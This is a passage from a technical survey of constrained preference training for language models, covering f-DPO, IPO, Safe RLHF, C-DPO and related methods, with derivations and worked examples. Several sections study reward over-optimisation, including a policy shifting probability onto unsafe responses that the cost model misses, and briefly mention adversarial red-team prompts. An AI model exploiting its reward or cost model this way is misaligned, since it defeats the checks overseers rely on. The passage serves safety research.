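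Another experiment trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews and scored them with a sentiment classifier. At the same divergence from the reference model, f-DPO reached a higher reward than PPO, even though PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. PPO was unstable with forward-KL or Jensen-Shannon penalties in its reward, because those penalties varied over a much wider range than the reverse-KL penalty. Moving the penalty from the reward into PPO's loss helped. The result supports the claim that unusual divergences are easier to use with a closed-form loss, though a different PPO implementation might narrow the gap between the two methods.

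Wang and colleagues also prove that a small divergence limits the loss of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For KL, the calibration error can grow by at most the average of 2√(2KL). Since that error can't exceed 1, the bound is uninformative once KL passes 0.125 nats, which is well below the targets of 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues used.

### Whether leaving KL means leaving DPO

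Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DPO Unchained*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that any method that departs from KL must also depart from DPO's blueprint for losses. They require the penalty in the RLHF objective to be the regret of a proper loss. A loss is proper if predicting the true distribution minimises the expected loss, and its regret here is the extra expected loss from predicting π_ref when the true distribution is π. DPO's log loss is also separable, meaning that the loss for each outcome depends only on the probability assigned to that outcome. With more than two outcomes, a loss that is both proper and separable must be the log loss, up to scaling and a constant, and the regret of the log loss is KL.

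The theorem doesn't contradict f-DPO, because most f-divergences are not regrets of proper losses. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that f-DPO falls outside their framework. The two papers generalise log(π/π_ref) in different ways, which overlap only when the function is a logarithm. f-DPO treats the expression as a function of a ratio and replaces it with f′(π/π_ref), while Zhou and colleagues treat it as a difference of two logarithms and replace it with a difference of two other functions.

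Whether the claim is right therefore depends on what counts as DPO's design. The claim holds if the design includes properness and separability, but f-DPO is a counterexample if the design means only inverting the RLHF solution, cancelling the prompt-only term and training on pairs. Zhou and colleagues justify properness on the grounds that a trained policy should be the best starting point for another round of training. However, this justification isn't specific to proper losses, because every f-divergence is also smallest when the new reference equals the trained policy. f-DPO is excluded by the additional requirement that the loss be an expected score. Zhou and colleagues also offer a way to leave KL and keep properness, by giving up strict separability and also scoring the probabilities of the outcomes that did not occur.

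### When each pair has one label

Most preference datasets contain one label for each pair, so the observed preference rate is 100% even if only 80% of annotators would prefer y_w. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, first posted in October 2023, that this undermines DPO's penalty. For a pair with one label, the loss −log σ(βh) keeps falling however large h gets. Under Bradley-Terry, a response that always wins must have an infinite reward advantage, which no finite β can offset, so in the limit the policy never gives the rejected response.

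Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less prone to this because its reward models underfit. Regularisation stops the reward model from assigning infinite scores, so the gap between scores stays finite and the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection. Stopping DPO early can limit the drift from the reference model, but the amount of drift then depends on training time as well as on β.

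Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), defines a response's reward as the probability that it beats a response drawn from a fixed comparison policy. IPO maximises this win probability minus β KL(π‖π_ref). Win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the rewards of two responses differ by at most 1, and the best policy's h can't exceed 1/β. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that IPO doesn't need the Bradley-Terry assumption.

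The loss follows from the same inversion. For an ordered pair, IPO regresses h on 1/β if the first response won and on 0 if it lost. Each labelled pair can appear in either order, and swapping the responses changes the sign of h. Averaging the two squared errors gives

½[(h − 1/β)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²).

Dropping the constant, which doesn't affect training, leaves the IPO loss, (h − 1/(2β))². This loss is lowest at a finite margin, where the policy's odds of y_w against y_l are e^(1/(2β)) times the reference policy's, and it rises again beyond that point.

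The table compares the two minimisers when only two responses exist, the reference policy gives each 0.5, and β = 1.

| Share of labels for y | π(y) under DPO | π(y) under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.600 | 0.525 |
| 80% | 0.800 | 0.574 |
| 99% | 0.990 | 0.620 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.622 |

Raising β to 10 brings the last IPO entry to 0.512 and leaves the DPO entry at 1.

Azar and colleagues prove that IPO's population loss has a single minimum when the comparison policy and the reference cover the same responses. Their tests on small artificial choice problems confirm where each loss has its minimum, but a language model trained briefly, using the same weights for many pairs, may stop far from that minimum.

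Staying near the reference policy can also prevent a model from learning to rank the preferred response higher. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still assign a higher probability to the rejected response than to the preferred one. This happens when the reference policy favours the rejected response by a factor of more than e^(1/(2β)). At β = 0.1 that factor is 148, which is small for whole responses because their probabilities are products over many tokens.

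Zhou and colleagues object to the shape of the IPO loss. Their framework excludes losses that fall and then rise, which they warn can cause optimisation problems. But the rise gives the IPO loss a unique target. If the loss stayed flat beyond that target, it would no longer discourage further drift within the pair.

### From a penalty to a margin

DPO's derivation works for more than drift. Suppose a developer wants to discourage some measurable property c(y), such as harm or length, at a fixed price α. The objective becomes

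E[r(x, y)] − αE[c(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

As with the Lagrangian at a fixed λ, the best policy is proportional to π_ref exp((r − αc)/β). Solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + αc(y) + β log Z(x).

Annotators judged the responses by r, so r is what belongs in the Bradley-Terry model. The term β log Z(x) cancels as before, and the loss becomes

−log σ(βh + α[c(y_w) − c(y_l)]).

The penalty becomes a margin that can be computed before training. If the preferred response has a higher cost than the rejected one, the margin is positive and the policy needs a smaller h to fit the label; if it has a lower cost, the policy needs a larger h. Switching to another divergence that f-DPO admits changes βh but not the margin.

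In the example, both the reward and the cost of A exceed those of B by 1. With α = 2 and β = 1, annotators prefer A 73% of the time, so the fitted policy must satisfy h + 2 = 1, which gives h = −1. The policy therefore gives B 2.7 times as often as A, reversing the annotators' preference without any change to the labels. Its probabilities for A, B and C are 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212, the same as RLHF would give with twice the cost subtracted from the reward.

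*A-IPO* (2025) applies the same algebra to a score for how well a response matches the user's inferred intent, adding a multiple of that score to the formula for r. The sign of the multiple is easy to get wrong. By the derivation above, a positive multiple makes matching responses less likely under the best policy, so encouraging them requires a negative one.

SimPO, a later variant of DPO, uses the same margin for every pair. A penalty on single responses can't produce a constant margin, because c(y_w) − c(y_l) changes sign when the responses swap places. Zhou and colleagues justify the constant margin by allowing annotators to abstain. With a margin of 1, two equally good responses each win 27% of the time, and the annotator declines to choose in the remaining 46%.

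The margin also has less effect when each pair has only one label. Adding a finite number inside −log σ(·) doesn't give the loss a minimum, so the ideal DPO policy still drives the rejected response's probability to zero, whatever α is. In practice, the margin acts through the size of the updates and through conflicting labels on similar pairs. IPO does not have this weakness, because the same substitution moves its target for h from 1/(2β) to 1/(2β) − α[c(y_w) − c(y_l)]/β, which is finite and depends on α.

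### Length as a worked case

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) test the rule most clearly in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They set c(y) to the number of tokens in the response, which gives a margin of α(|y_w| − |y_l|). They trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons and on summaries of Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 to judge 256 sampled responses per model against the preferred responses in the data.

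Annotators had only a slight preference for longer answers. Preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogue data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summary data. Ordinary DPO nevertheless produced answers about twice as long on average as those in the data, and a smaller β made them even longer. The penalty kept average lengths much closer to those of the model before preference training, though somewhat above them.

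At the same β, the length penalty did not significantly change win rates, raising them slightly on dialogue and lowering them slightly on summaries. Park and colleagues found a gain when they compared models with similar average lengths. Penalised models with a small β matched the length of ordinary DPO models with β = 0.5 but won close to 20% more often on dialogue and 15% more often on summaries. They also had higher KL divergence from the reference model. A large β had kept answers short by limiting every kind of change to the model, while the penalty limited only changes in length. GPT-4's bias towards long answers probably didn't create this advantage, because the compared models had similar average lengths.

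In a longer dialogue run with β = 0.1, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch. After that, its response length and KL kept growing, but its win rate did not. The penalised run improved steadily over two epochs and ended with a higher win rate, at less than 40% of ordinary DPO's KL and almost half its response length.

Park and colleagues describe the margin as a learning rate for each example. At the start of training, an ordinary pair has weight 0.5 (leaving out the common factor β). With α = 0.01, the weight is 0.27 if the preferred response is 100 tokens longer and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. The paper uses α = 0.05 to compare summary lengths, and α = 0.2 and 0.5 to compare win rates. When the preferred summary is 10 tokens longer, α = 0.05 reduces the initial weight to 0.38, while α = 0.5 reduces it to 0.007, so the pair has almost no effect at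 first.

Developers can also reduce length without adding a length penalty. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the loss computes a response's likelihood so that extra length counts for less, and reports outputs 10–40% shorter with better performance.

### Why a margin cannot enforce an average

Park and colleagues chose α by hand, and their loss contains no length limit. A developer who wanted responses to average at most 80 tokens would have to train with one value of α, sample responses from the model, measure their average length, and try another value if it was too high. This is the trial-and-error search that Ramirez and colleagues criticise.

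The margin formula alone does not give the correct α, which depends on the rewards, the reference policy and β together, because these determine which responses the policy gives. In the three-response example with β = 1, α = 2.88 makes 10% of responses unsafe, which just meets an expected-cost limit of 0.1. If annotators are surer of their preferences and every reward doubles, the same α makes 27% of responses unsafe, and meeting the limit takes α = 4.07. The costs, and therefore the margins for a given α, are the same in both cases. Minimising the loss finds the best policy for the α it contains but does not show how to change α, because the loss does not include the limit d. Methods that find α as a multiplier, from early 2024, add a separate step to estimate the policy's average cost.

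## Constrained RLHF with a cost model and a learned multiplier (from late 2023)

In late 2023, Dai and colleagues developed Safe RLHF, which relies on a multiplier that adjusts with the average cost of the policy's sampled responses. They started from Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples. It gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts.

### Separate labels and a cost model with a defined zero

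An annotator who can give only one label has to decide whether helpfulness or harmlessness matters more, for example when a user asks how to become a serial killer and one response answers in full while another refuses. Dai and colleagues asked for the two judgements separately. Annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant posing no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They then ranked each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. The group released its data, and later researchers use the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset as a standard test.

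The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. Harm rankings alone can't train a usable cost model, because pairwise comparisons leave the zero point undefined. Dai and colleagues fix it with the safety labels. Let y_h be the more harmful response in a pair, y_s the less harmful one, and s(y) equal +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The loss for the pair is

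−log σ(c(y_h) − c(y_s)) − log σ(s(y_h) c(y_h)) − log σ(s(y_s) c(y_s)).

The first term ranks the two responses. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. For example, a safe response with a cost of 1 adds 1.31 to the loss, while one with a cost of −1 adds 0.31. Dai and colleagues interpret these terms as comparisons with an imaginary response on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero. In a separate test, they used the raw scores of a plain safety classifier as the cost, and training reduced harm much less than it did with the cost model.

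Safe responses can still offset unsafe ones in the average cost. The limit on that average was −3 in the later training rounds. If every safe response had a cost of −5 and every unsafe one a cost of +5, one response in five could be unsafe within that limit.

### How reward, cost and λ enter the update

PPO estimates an advantage for each token, meaning how much better the outcome was than expected. Safe RLHF estimates one advantage for reward and one for cost, and it assigns half of the KL penalty to each:

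r̂ = r − (β/2) log(π/π_ref)

ĉ = c + (β/2) log(π/π_ref)

The policy update then uses the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage, divided by 1 + λ. The division stops the updates from growing as λ grows. Leaving aside PPO's clipping, substituting r̂ and ĉ gives the objective

(E[r] − λE[c])/(1 + λ) − (β/2) KL(π‖π_ref).

This differs from the Lagrangian with a fixed β. Multiplying through by 1 + λ shows that the weight on KL, relative to reward, is (1 + λ)β/2, so raising λ also keeps the policy closer to the reference. As λ goes to infinity, the best policy approaches π_ref exp(−2c/β). In the three-response example with β = 2, the probability of the unsafe response A never falls below 0.155, so no value of λ can satisfy a limit of 0.1. Dai and colleagues used β = 0.1, which lowers this minimum to about one in a billion. The normalisation was therefore harmless in their runs, but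 with a much larger β it could make the constraint impossible to meet.

The training loss also includes a term for imitating the original instruction data, which sits outside the division by 1 + λ.

To update the multiplier, Safe RLHF keeps a moving average C̄ of the cost scores and applies

ln λ_{k+1} = ln λ_k + ηλ_k(C̄_k − d),

where d is the limit on average cost and η is a step size. (Dai and colleagues write the limit as −d.) Like Ziegler and colleagues' adaptive controller, this update keeps the multiplier positive. However, the step is proportional to λ, so a small multiplier reacts slowly. With η = 0.04, as in the second and third rounds, and an average cost one unit over the limit, λ needs about 225 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1, but only about 24 more to reach 10. If the policy becomes unsafe late in training, after λ has fallen, it can stay over the limit for some time.

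### Solving the three-response example

Dual ascent reached λ = 2.88 for a limit of 0.1 in repeated steps, but the example is small enough to solve directly. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the best policy for any λ gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^(2−λ), e and 1. Only A has a cost, so an average cost of exactly 0.1 means that A has a tenth of the total, or a ninth of what B and C have together:

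e^(2−λ) = (e + 1)/9 = 0.413.

Taking logarithms gives λ = 2 + 0.88 = 2.88.

| | No limit | Expected cost at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier λ | 0 | 2.88 |
| Probabilities of A, B and C | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.100, 0.658, 0.242 |
| Average reward | 1.58 | 0.86 |
| KL from π_ref | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Reward minus KL | 1.31 | 0.61 |

B remains e times as likely as C, because the multiplier doesn't change the relative probability of two responses with the same cost. The limit lowers the objective by 0.70 in total. For small changes, the multiplier is the rate at which the objective rises as the limit is loosened, so loosening it from 0.10 to 0.11 would recover about 0.029.

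For more complicated cases, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* derives a function of λ alone whose minimum is the right multiplier. For one prompt it is

g(λ) = β log E_ref[exp((r − λc)/β)] + λd,

where E_ref averages over the reference policy's responses. Its slope is d minus the best policy's average cost at that λ. The average cost falls as λ rises, at a rate of Var(c)/β, so a binary search finds the answer.

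The same rate determines whether dual ascent converges. At the solution, the variance of the cost is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so each update multiplies the remaining error in λ by about 1 − 0.09η. With η = 5, the error shrinks to 55% of its previous size. With η above about 22, each update overshoots and leaves a larger error than before. This calculation assumes the policy reaches its optimum between updates, which a language model in training doesn't do.

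### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times and called the resulting models Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round they sampled three to six responses per prompt from the latest model, collected new labels, and trained new reward and cost models before training the policy. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also tried by hand to make the latest model misbehave and added the prompts that worked, such as requests to play a bigoted character or to list the benefits of something harmful. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 afterwards. Each round used the previous round's model as its reference policy, so no single KL penalty applied to the total drift from the starting model.

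Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses on the evaluation prompts to be harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human annotators and GPT-4 also compared the models' responses in pairs, and the researchers converted the results to Elo scores. The table shows Beaver-v3's gain over Alpaca-7B.

| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | +364 | +238 |
| GPT-4 | +245 | +268 |

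On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 238 means winning about 80% of comparisons, and a gain of 364 means winning about 89%.

The improvement can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because the three rounds also added new data and adversarial prompts. Two experiments on first-round data come closer to isolating the method's effect. In one, annotators gave a single overall preference for the same responses, and the researchers trained with ordinary RLHF. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved far less than under Safe RLHF, which supports labelling the two separately.

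The other experiment replaced λ with a fixed weight ν on cost, using the reward r − νc with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better overall but were still worse than Safe RLHF in GPT-4's evaluation.

That last result is surprising, since in theory a fixed weight equal to the right multiplier gives the same policy. The best weight may lie between the tested values. The fixed-weight reward is also not divided by 1 + ν, so those runs differed from Safe RLHF in the relative strength of the KL and imitation terms. The experiment is good evidence that an adjustable multiplier removes the need to search for a weight, but weaker evidence that it beats a well-chosen fixed weight.

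In a later comparison on Llama-3.2-3B, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* found that Safe RLHF had a better trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness than the alternatives, which included a DPO-based safety method and several methods that change how the model generates text without changing the model itself. The result is more credible because the paper promotes one of those alternatives. The paper also gives some reason to doubt language models as judges. Across methods, GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver project's own reward and cost models. A judge that mostly rates overall quality will have trouble detecting a trade-off between the two goals. The Beaver models separate the two goals, but they were trained on labels much like those used to produce the policies they were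 judging.

### Limits on reward models

A multiplier can also stop a policy from over-optimising a reward. Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* to address the eventual fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues measured. They combined several component rewards and looked for each one's proxy point, the score beyond which a higher reward no longer means better quality.

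*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the two-stage method to a single learned reward model. The first stage trains policies to maximise the reward without a KL penalty, then plots their scores against a trusted "gold" model to find the proxy point. The second stage makes KL the objective and reward the constraint, training a new policy to stay as close as possible to the reference while its reward reaches that point.

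In the three-response example, suppose the proxy point is an average reward of 1.3. Of the policies that reach this average, the one closest to the reference is proportional to π_ref exp(μr), where μ is the multiplier on reward. Solving for μ gives 0.466, and A, B and C get probabilities of 0.495, 0.310 and 0.195. Ordinary RLHF gives the same policy with β = 1/0.466 = 2.15. With one reward model, the method therefore searches automatically for the β that gives a chosen reward. With several, each reward has its own multiplier, so the method also sets their relative weights, which a single β cannot do.

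Finding a proxy point and finding the best KL target both require a trusted measure of quality. A proxy point may also move when training optimises several rewards together, because the policies that reach a given score on one reward will then differ from those trained on that reward alone.

### When no multiplier gives the right policy

The equivalence between a limit and the right multiplier depends on being able to choose any probability distribution as the policy. Suppose instead that a network could represent only three policies. The objective below is average reward minus KL, with β = 1.

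| Policy | Probabilities of A, B and C | Average cost | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.665 | 1.31 |
| V | 0.100, 0.300, 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.30 |
| W | 0, 0.731, 0.269 | 0 | 0.21 |

With a limit of 0.1, V is the best permitted policy. After subtracting λ times the cost, V beats W only if λ is below 0.85 and beats U only if λ is above 1.79, so no multiplier selects V. Dual ascent would alternate between U and W around λ = 1.65, where the Lagrangian is 0.38. The duality gap is the difference between 0.38 and V's 0.30.

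A real network can represent far more policies, which should make the gap much smaller. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, prove that multiplier-based methods can find the best constrained policy up to an error that depends on what the language model can represent. Their method trains the policy to maximise the Lagrangian for the current λ, then adjusts λ and repeats. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* argues that this method needs a near-complete training run for each value of λ, and that each run still finds only an approximate maximum.

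Safe RLHF avoids that expense by updating the policy and λ together, but the two can then circle the solution without converging. In the simplest example, x is updated to raise the product xy and y is updated to lower it. The updates are x + ηy and y − ηx, and the solution is x = y = 0. Each step multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + η²), so with η = 0.1 the distance grows by 64% over 100 steps. Theory for such problems usually guarantees only that the average over all steps approaches the solution, whereas developers deploy the last policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence* notes that this gap in the theory affects Safe RLHF and also C-DPO and PD-DPO, which use multipliers in DPO-style training. Training can still work without the guarantee, and Dai and colleagues' runs did end with usable models.

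*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence* uses an optimistic update. Each round takes a trial step for the policy and λ, returns to the starting point, and then takes the real step for each using the other's trial value. The update to λ therefore accounts for where the policy is heading, which damps the circling. The paper proves that the last policy converges to the constrained optimum under three conditions: some policy satisfies every constraint by a margin, rewards are bounded, and the reference policy gives every allowed response some probability. This result assumes the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. For neural networks, the paper proves only that the last policy ends up near the optimum, at a distance that depends on estimation error and on which policies the network can represent.

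Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, would abandon learned multipliers altogether. They argue that multipliers are laborious to tune and make training unstable, and that guarantees about an average over training steps are useless when nobody can average large models in the required way. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) − λ max(0, E[c] − d)

with a fixed λ. Unlike an ordinary penalty, this one disappears once the policy meets the limit. In the three-response example, an ordinary penalty with λ = 5 would reduce A's probability to 0.013, far below what a limit of 0.1 requires. The CS-RLHF penalty with λ = 5 gives A exactly 0.100, and so does any other weight above 2.88. A developer needs a weight that is large enough, which is much easier to choose than the exact one. The penalty also selects V in the three-policy case whenever λ exceeds 1.79.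 That is a better argument for it than the complaint about averages, because no multiplier can select V.

Pandit and colleagues state a theorem that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max bounds the absolute value of the reward. Their reasoning is that a policy can't gain more reward by breaking the limit than it loses to the penalty. But if rewards can be negative, the gain can be as large as 2R_max, so λ must be twice as large. For example, at λ = R_max/ε, a policy with reward R_max that exceeds the limit by 1.5ε would still beat a compliant policy with reward −R_max.

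Even the smaller weight can be impractical. With rewards between 0 and 2 and ε = 0.01, the theorem requires λ = 200. The penalty starts abruptly at the limit, so a noisy cost estimate near that point would cause large jumps in the updates. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate weight chosen without reference to R_max. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy, the same assumption that causes problems for multipliers. Despite the word "certifiable", the limit applies only to the average cost, as they acknowledge.

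Human evaluators preferred CS-RLHF's responses in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. CS-RLHF uses a different cost model and penalty, so this figure doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

### Testing the limit on new responses

Training adjusts the policy using noisy cost estimates, so a model can appear to meet the limit and still exceed it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts before training. It trains with a multiplier on a deliberately pessimistic limit, which adds a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to its average. It then scores the finished policy's responses to the unused prompts and computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost:

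average + t × (standard deviation)/√m,

where m is the number of test responses and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model, and the developer can fall back on the old one.

In the three-response example, a policy that gives response A a tenth of the time has a cost with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 4,000 test responses and a 10% tolerance for error, the second term is about 0.006, so a policy needs an average cost of 0.094 or less on the test to pass a limit of 0.1. A policy whose true average cost is slightly over 0.1 would pass less than about 10% of the time.

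The experiments are less informative than the theorem. With a 10% tolerance, all 30 trial runs on Qwen2-1.5B passed the test and met the limit on a larger set of prompts. Zero failures in 30 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, and because every model passed, the trials include no case of the test rejecting a bad model. In another experiment, with one run per limit, HC-RLHF met all five average-cost limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12.

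On 100 prompts, GPT-4 compared responses from Llama-3.2-3B models trained with either HC-RLHF or Safe RLHF. It rated the HC-RLHF response more helpful 55 times and the Safe RLHF response more helpful 30 times. For harmlessness, the counts were 46 and 29, a difference close to what chance could produce.

The guarantee assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the test used, but people trying to break a model won't. It also applies to the cost model's scores rather than to harm itself. HC-RLHF further weakens the link between scores and harm by dropping the safety-label terms from the cost model's loss. Without those terms, nothing fixes the zero point of the scores, so a certified average of 0 or −12 doesn't correspond to any particular rate of harmful responses.

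### Harms the limit can miss

In the first Safe RLHF round, the cost model classified 95.6% of test responses correctly as safe or unsafe. Its accuracy was 84.5% and 85.9% in the next two rounds, which included adversarial prompts. In all three rounds, the model ranked only about three quarters of pairs correctly.

Optimisation can magnify such errors. Suppose that in the three-response example the cost model detects 90% of the unsafe A responses but gives the other 10% a cost of 0. Training to a measured average cost of 0.1 now requires λ = 2.60.

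| Type of response | No limit | Measured cost at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A, recognised as unsafe | 0.599 | 0.100 |
| A, missed by the cost model | 0.067 | 0.149 |
| B | 0.245 | 0.549 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.202 |

The policy meets the limit, yet a quarter of its responses are unsafe. The constraint takes probability from the unsafe responses that the cost model recognises and spreads it over all other responses, which more than doubles the probability of the unsafe responses that the cost model misses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* describes the same danger for reward models, which RLHF keeps using to score responses unlike their training data. Safe RLHF's repeated rounds help because annotators label the new policy's responses, and the next cost model can learn from those labels.

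Pandit and colleagues attribute some of the errors to the cost model's loss. With k responses to a prompt, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs but only k safety labels, so they argue that the rankings outweigh the labels and push some safe responses' scores above zero. But the loss that Dai and colleagues give includes both responses' labels in every pair, so it has twice as many label terms as ranking terms. If the labels are consistent and the model can score each response freely, that loss always pushes safe responses' scores below zero.

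The examples from Pandit and colleagues are more persuasive. In one, a user writing a novel asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response says that this is impossible without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scored that response 0.80, which counts as unsafe, apparently because of its keywords. Pandit and colleagues' own cost model, a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, scored it 0.05 and agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time. False positives like the 0.80 score raise λ when there is no harm, which makes the model being trained less helpful without making it safer.

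Even with a perfect cost model, a constraint on average cost can miss rare, severe harm. A policy whose responses cost 0 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 100 in the other has the same average as one whose every response costs 0.1, but its worst 1% of responses average 10. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) therefore constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its method, RAD, sorts the responses of the policy and of the reference by cost and compares them at each rank, so that the median is compared with the median and the worst 1% with the worst 1%. It adds up the improvements over the reference and uses a multiplier to keep the total above a chosen amount. Developers can give the worst ranks more weight.

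The total includes only the ranks where the policy has improved, so with equal weights, a policy could meet the requirement by making ordinary responses much safer even if its worst responses became more harmful. The paper's guarantee of lower risk holds in full only if no rank gets worse, which Chittepu and colleagues expect to be roughly true by the end of training. Putting all the weight on the worst ranks avoids most of this problem.

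The comparison of RAD with Safe RLHF used Qwen2.5-3B and three random seeds. The cost model scored the safety of responses to the BeaverTails test prompts, and GPT-4o-mini judged which response was less harmful on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training.

| Method | Safe responses, BeaverTails | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | |
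| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| RAD, weight rising with cost rank (power) | 96% | 30.4% / 48.9% / 20.7% |
| RAD, only the worst ranks (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |

Equal weights brought no gain over Safe RLHF, so the benefit came from emphasising the worst responses. As designed, the version that counted only the worst ranks had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost among its worst responses. It also scored lower on helpfulness under the reward model. The BeaverTails figures come from the same cost model that guided training, so they can't reveal harms that the model doesn't detect. HarmBench is a better check because it uses a separate judge. The power weighting has the clearest lead there, and its win and loss rates varied by only two or three points between seeds.

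## The multiplier carried over to DPO (from early 2024)

For a fixed λ, the constrained problem is ordinary RLHF with the net reward r − λc, so DPO can solve it in principle. But annotators compare responses for helpfulness or for harm, not by r − λc, so a DPO-style method has to combine the two kinds of judgement. It also has to find λ, which depends on the average cost of the model's own responses, and DPO doesn't generate any during training.

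Liu, Zheng and Sun's C-DPO (*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, 2024) relabels existing pairs by r − λc, runs DPO and adjusts λ. SACPO, from Wachi, Tran and colleagues (*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, 2024), trains for helpfulness and then for safety. Huang and colleagues calculate λ before they train the policy, either with reward and cost models (MoCAN) or without them (PeCAN). PD-DPO, from Du and colleagues, also trains in two stages but adds a rule for updating λ.

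| Method | Models trained | Source of costs | Source of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-DPO | Reward model, cost model, policy | Cost model | Repeated DPO runs |
| SACPO | Helpful policy, final policy | Safety comparisons | Chosen by hand |
| MoCAN | Reward model, cost model, policy | Cost model | Scored responses from π_ref |
| PeCAN | Helpful policy, safe policy, final policy | Safe policy's log-probabilities | Responses from π_ref |
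| PD-DPO | Helpful policy, final policy | Safety comparisons | Repeated runs in theory, mostly fixed by hand in experiments |

### How λ changes the labels

Suppose a dataset contains each pair from the three-response example equally often, with β = 1 and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Replacing r with r − λc changes how often each response wins, which moves the minimum of the DPO loss.

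| | λ = 0 | λ = 2 | λ = 2.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that A beats B | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Chance that A beats C | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Chance that B beats C | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Average cost of the best policy | 0.665 | 0.212 | 0.100 |
| Lowest possible DPO loss | 0.510 | 0.619 | 0.526 |

At λ = 2.88, which meets the limit of 0.1, relabelling cuts A's chance of beating B from 0.73 to 0.13. The cost-penalty margin derived earlier would give the same policies without changing any labels.

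With λ = 2, the average cost is 0.21, twice the limit, but the training loss doesn't show this. The policy fits its labels perfectly, so its loss is as low as those labels allow. Comparing losses across multipliers doesn't help either, because the lowest loss in the table is at λ = 0, where two thirds of responses are unsafe.

### C-DPO: relabel, train, measure, repeat

Liu and colleagues used ready-made reward and cost models that Safe RLHF had also used. Their procedure was as follows:

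1. Score both responses in each of 15,000 pairs for reward and cost. These scores never change, so this step happens only once.
2. For the current λ, label the response with the higher r − λc as the preferred one.
3. Train a policy with DPO on the new labels.
4. Sample four responses to each of 1,000 training prompts, average their costs, and raise λ by 0.04 times the excess over the limit (or lower it if the average is under the limit).
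5. Return to step 2.

λ started at 0.5 and the limit was 0. After 15 rounds, the method returns the policy with the highest average reward among those that measured under the limit. λ settled at about 0.4. This is dual ascent with DPO in place of reinforcement learning, and Huang and colleagues object that every change to λ requires another policy to be trained.

Liu and colleagues prove that DPO on the relabelled pairs gives the best policy for each λ. The proof assumes that the labels are drawn at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities for r − λc, that there are enough of them to determine r − λc, and that the policy can take any form. The proof doesn't bound the cost of the policy the whole procedure returns.

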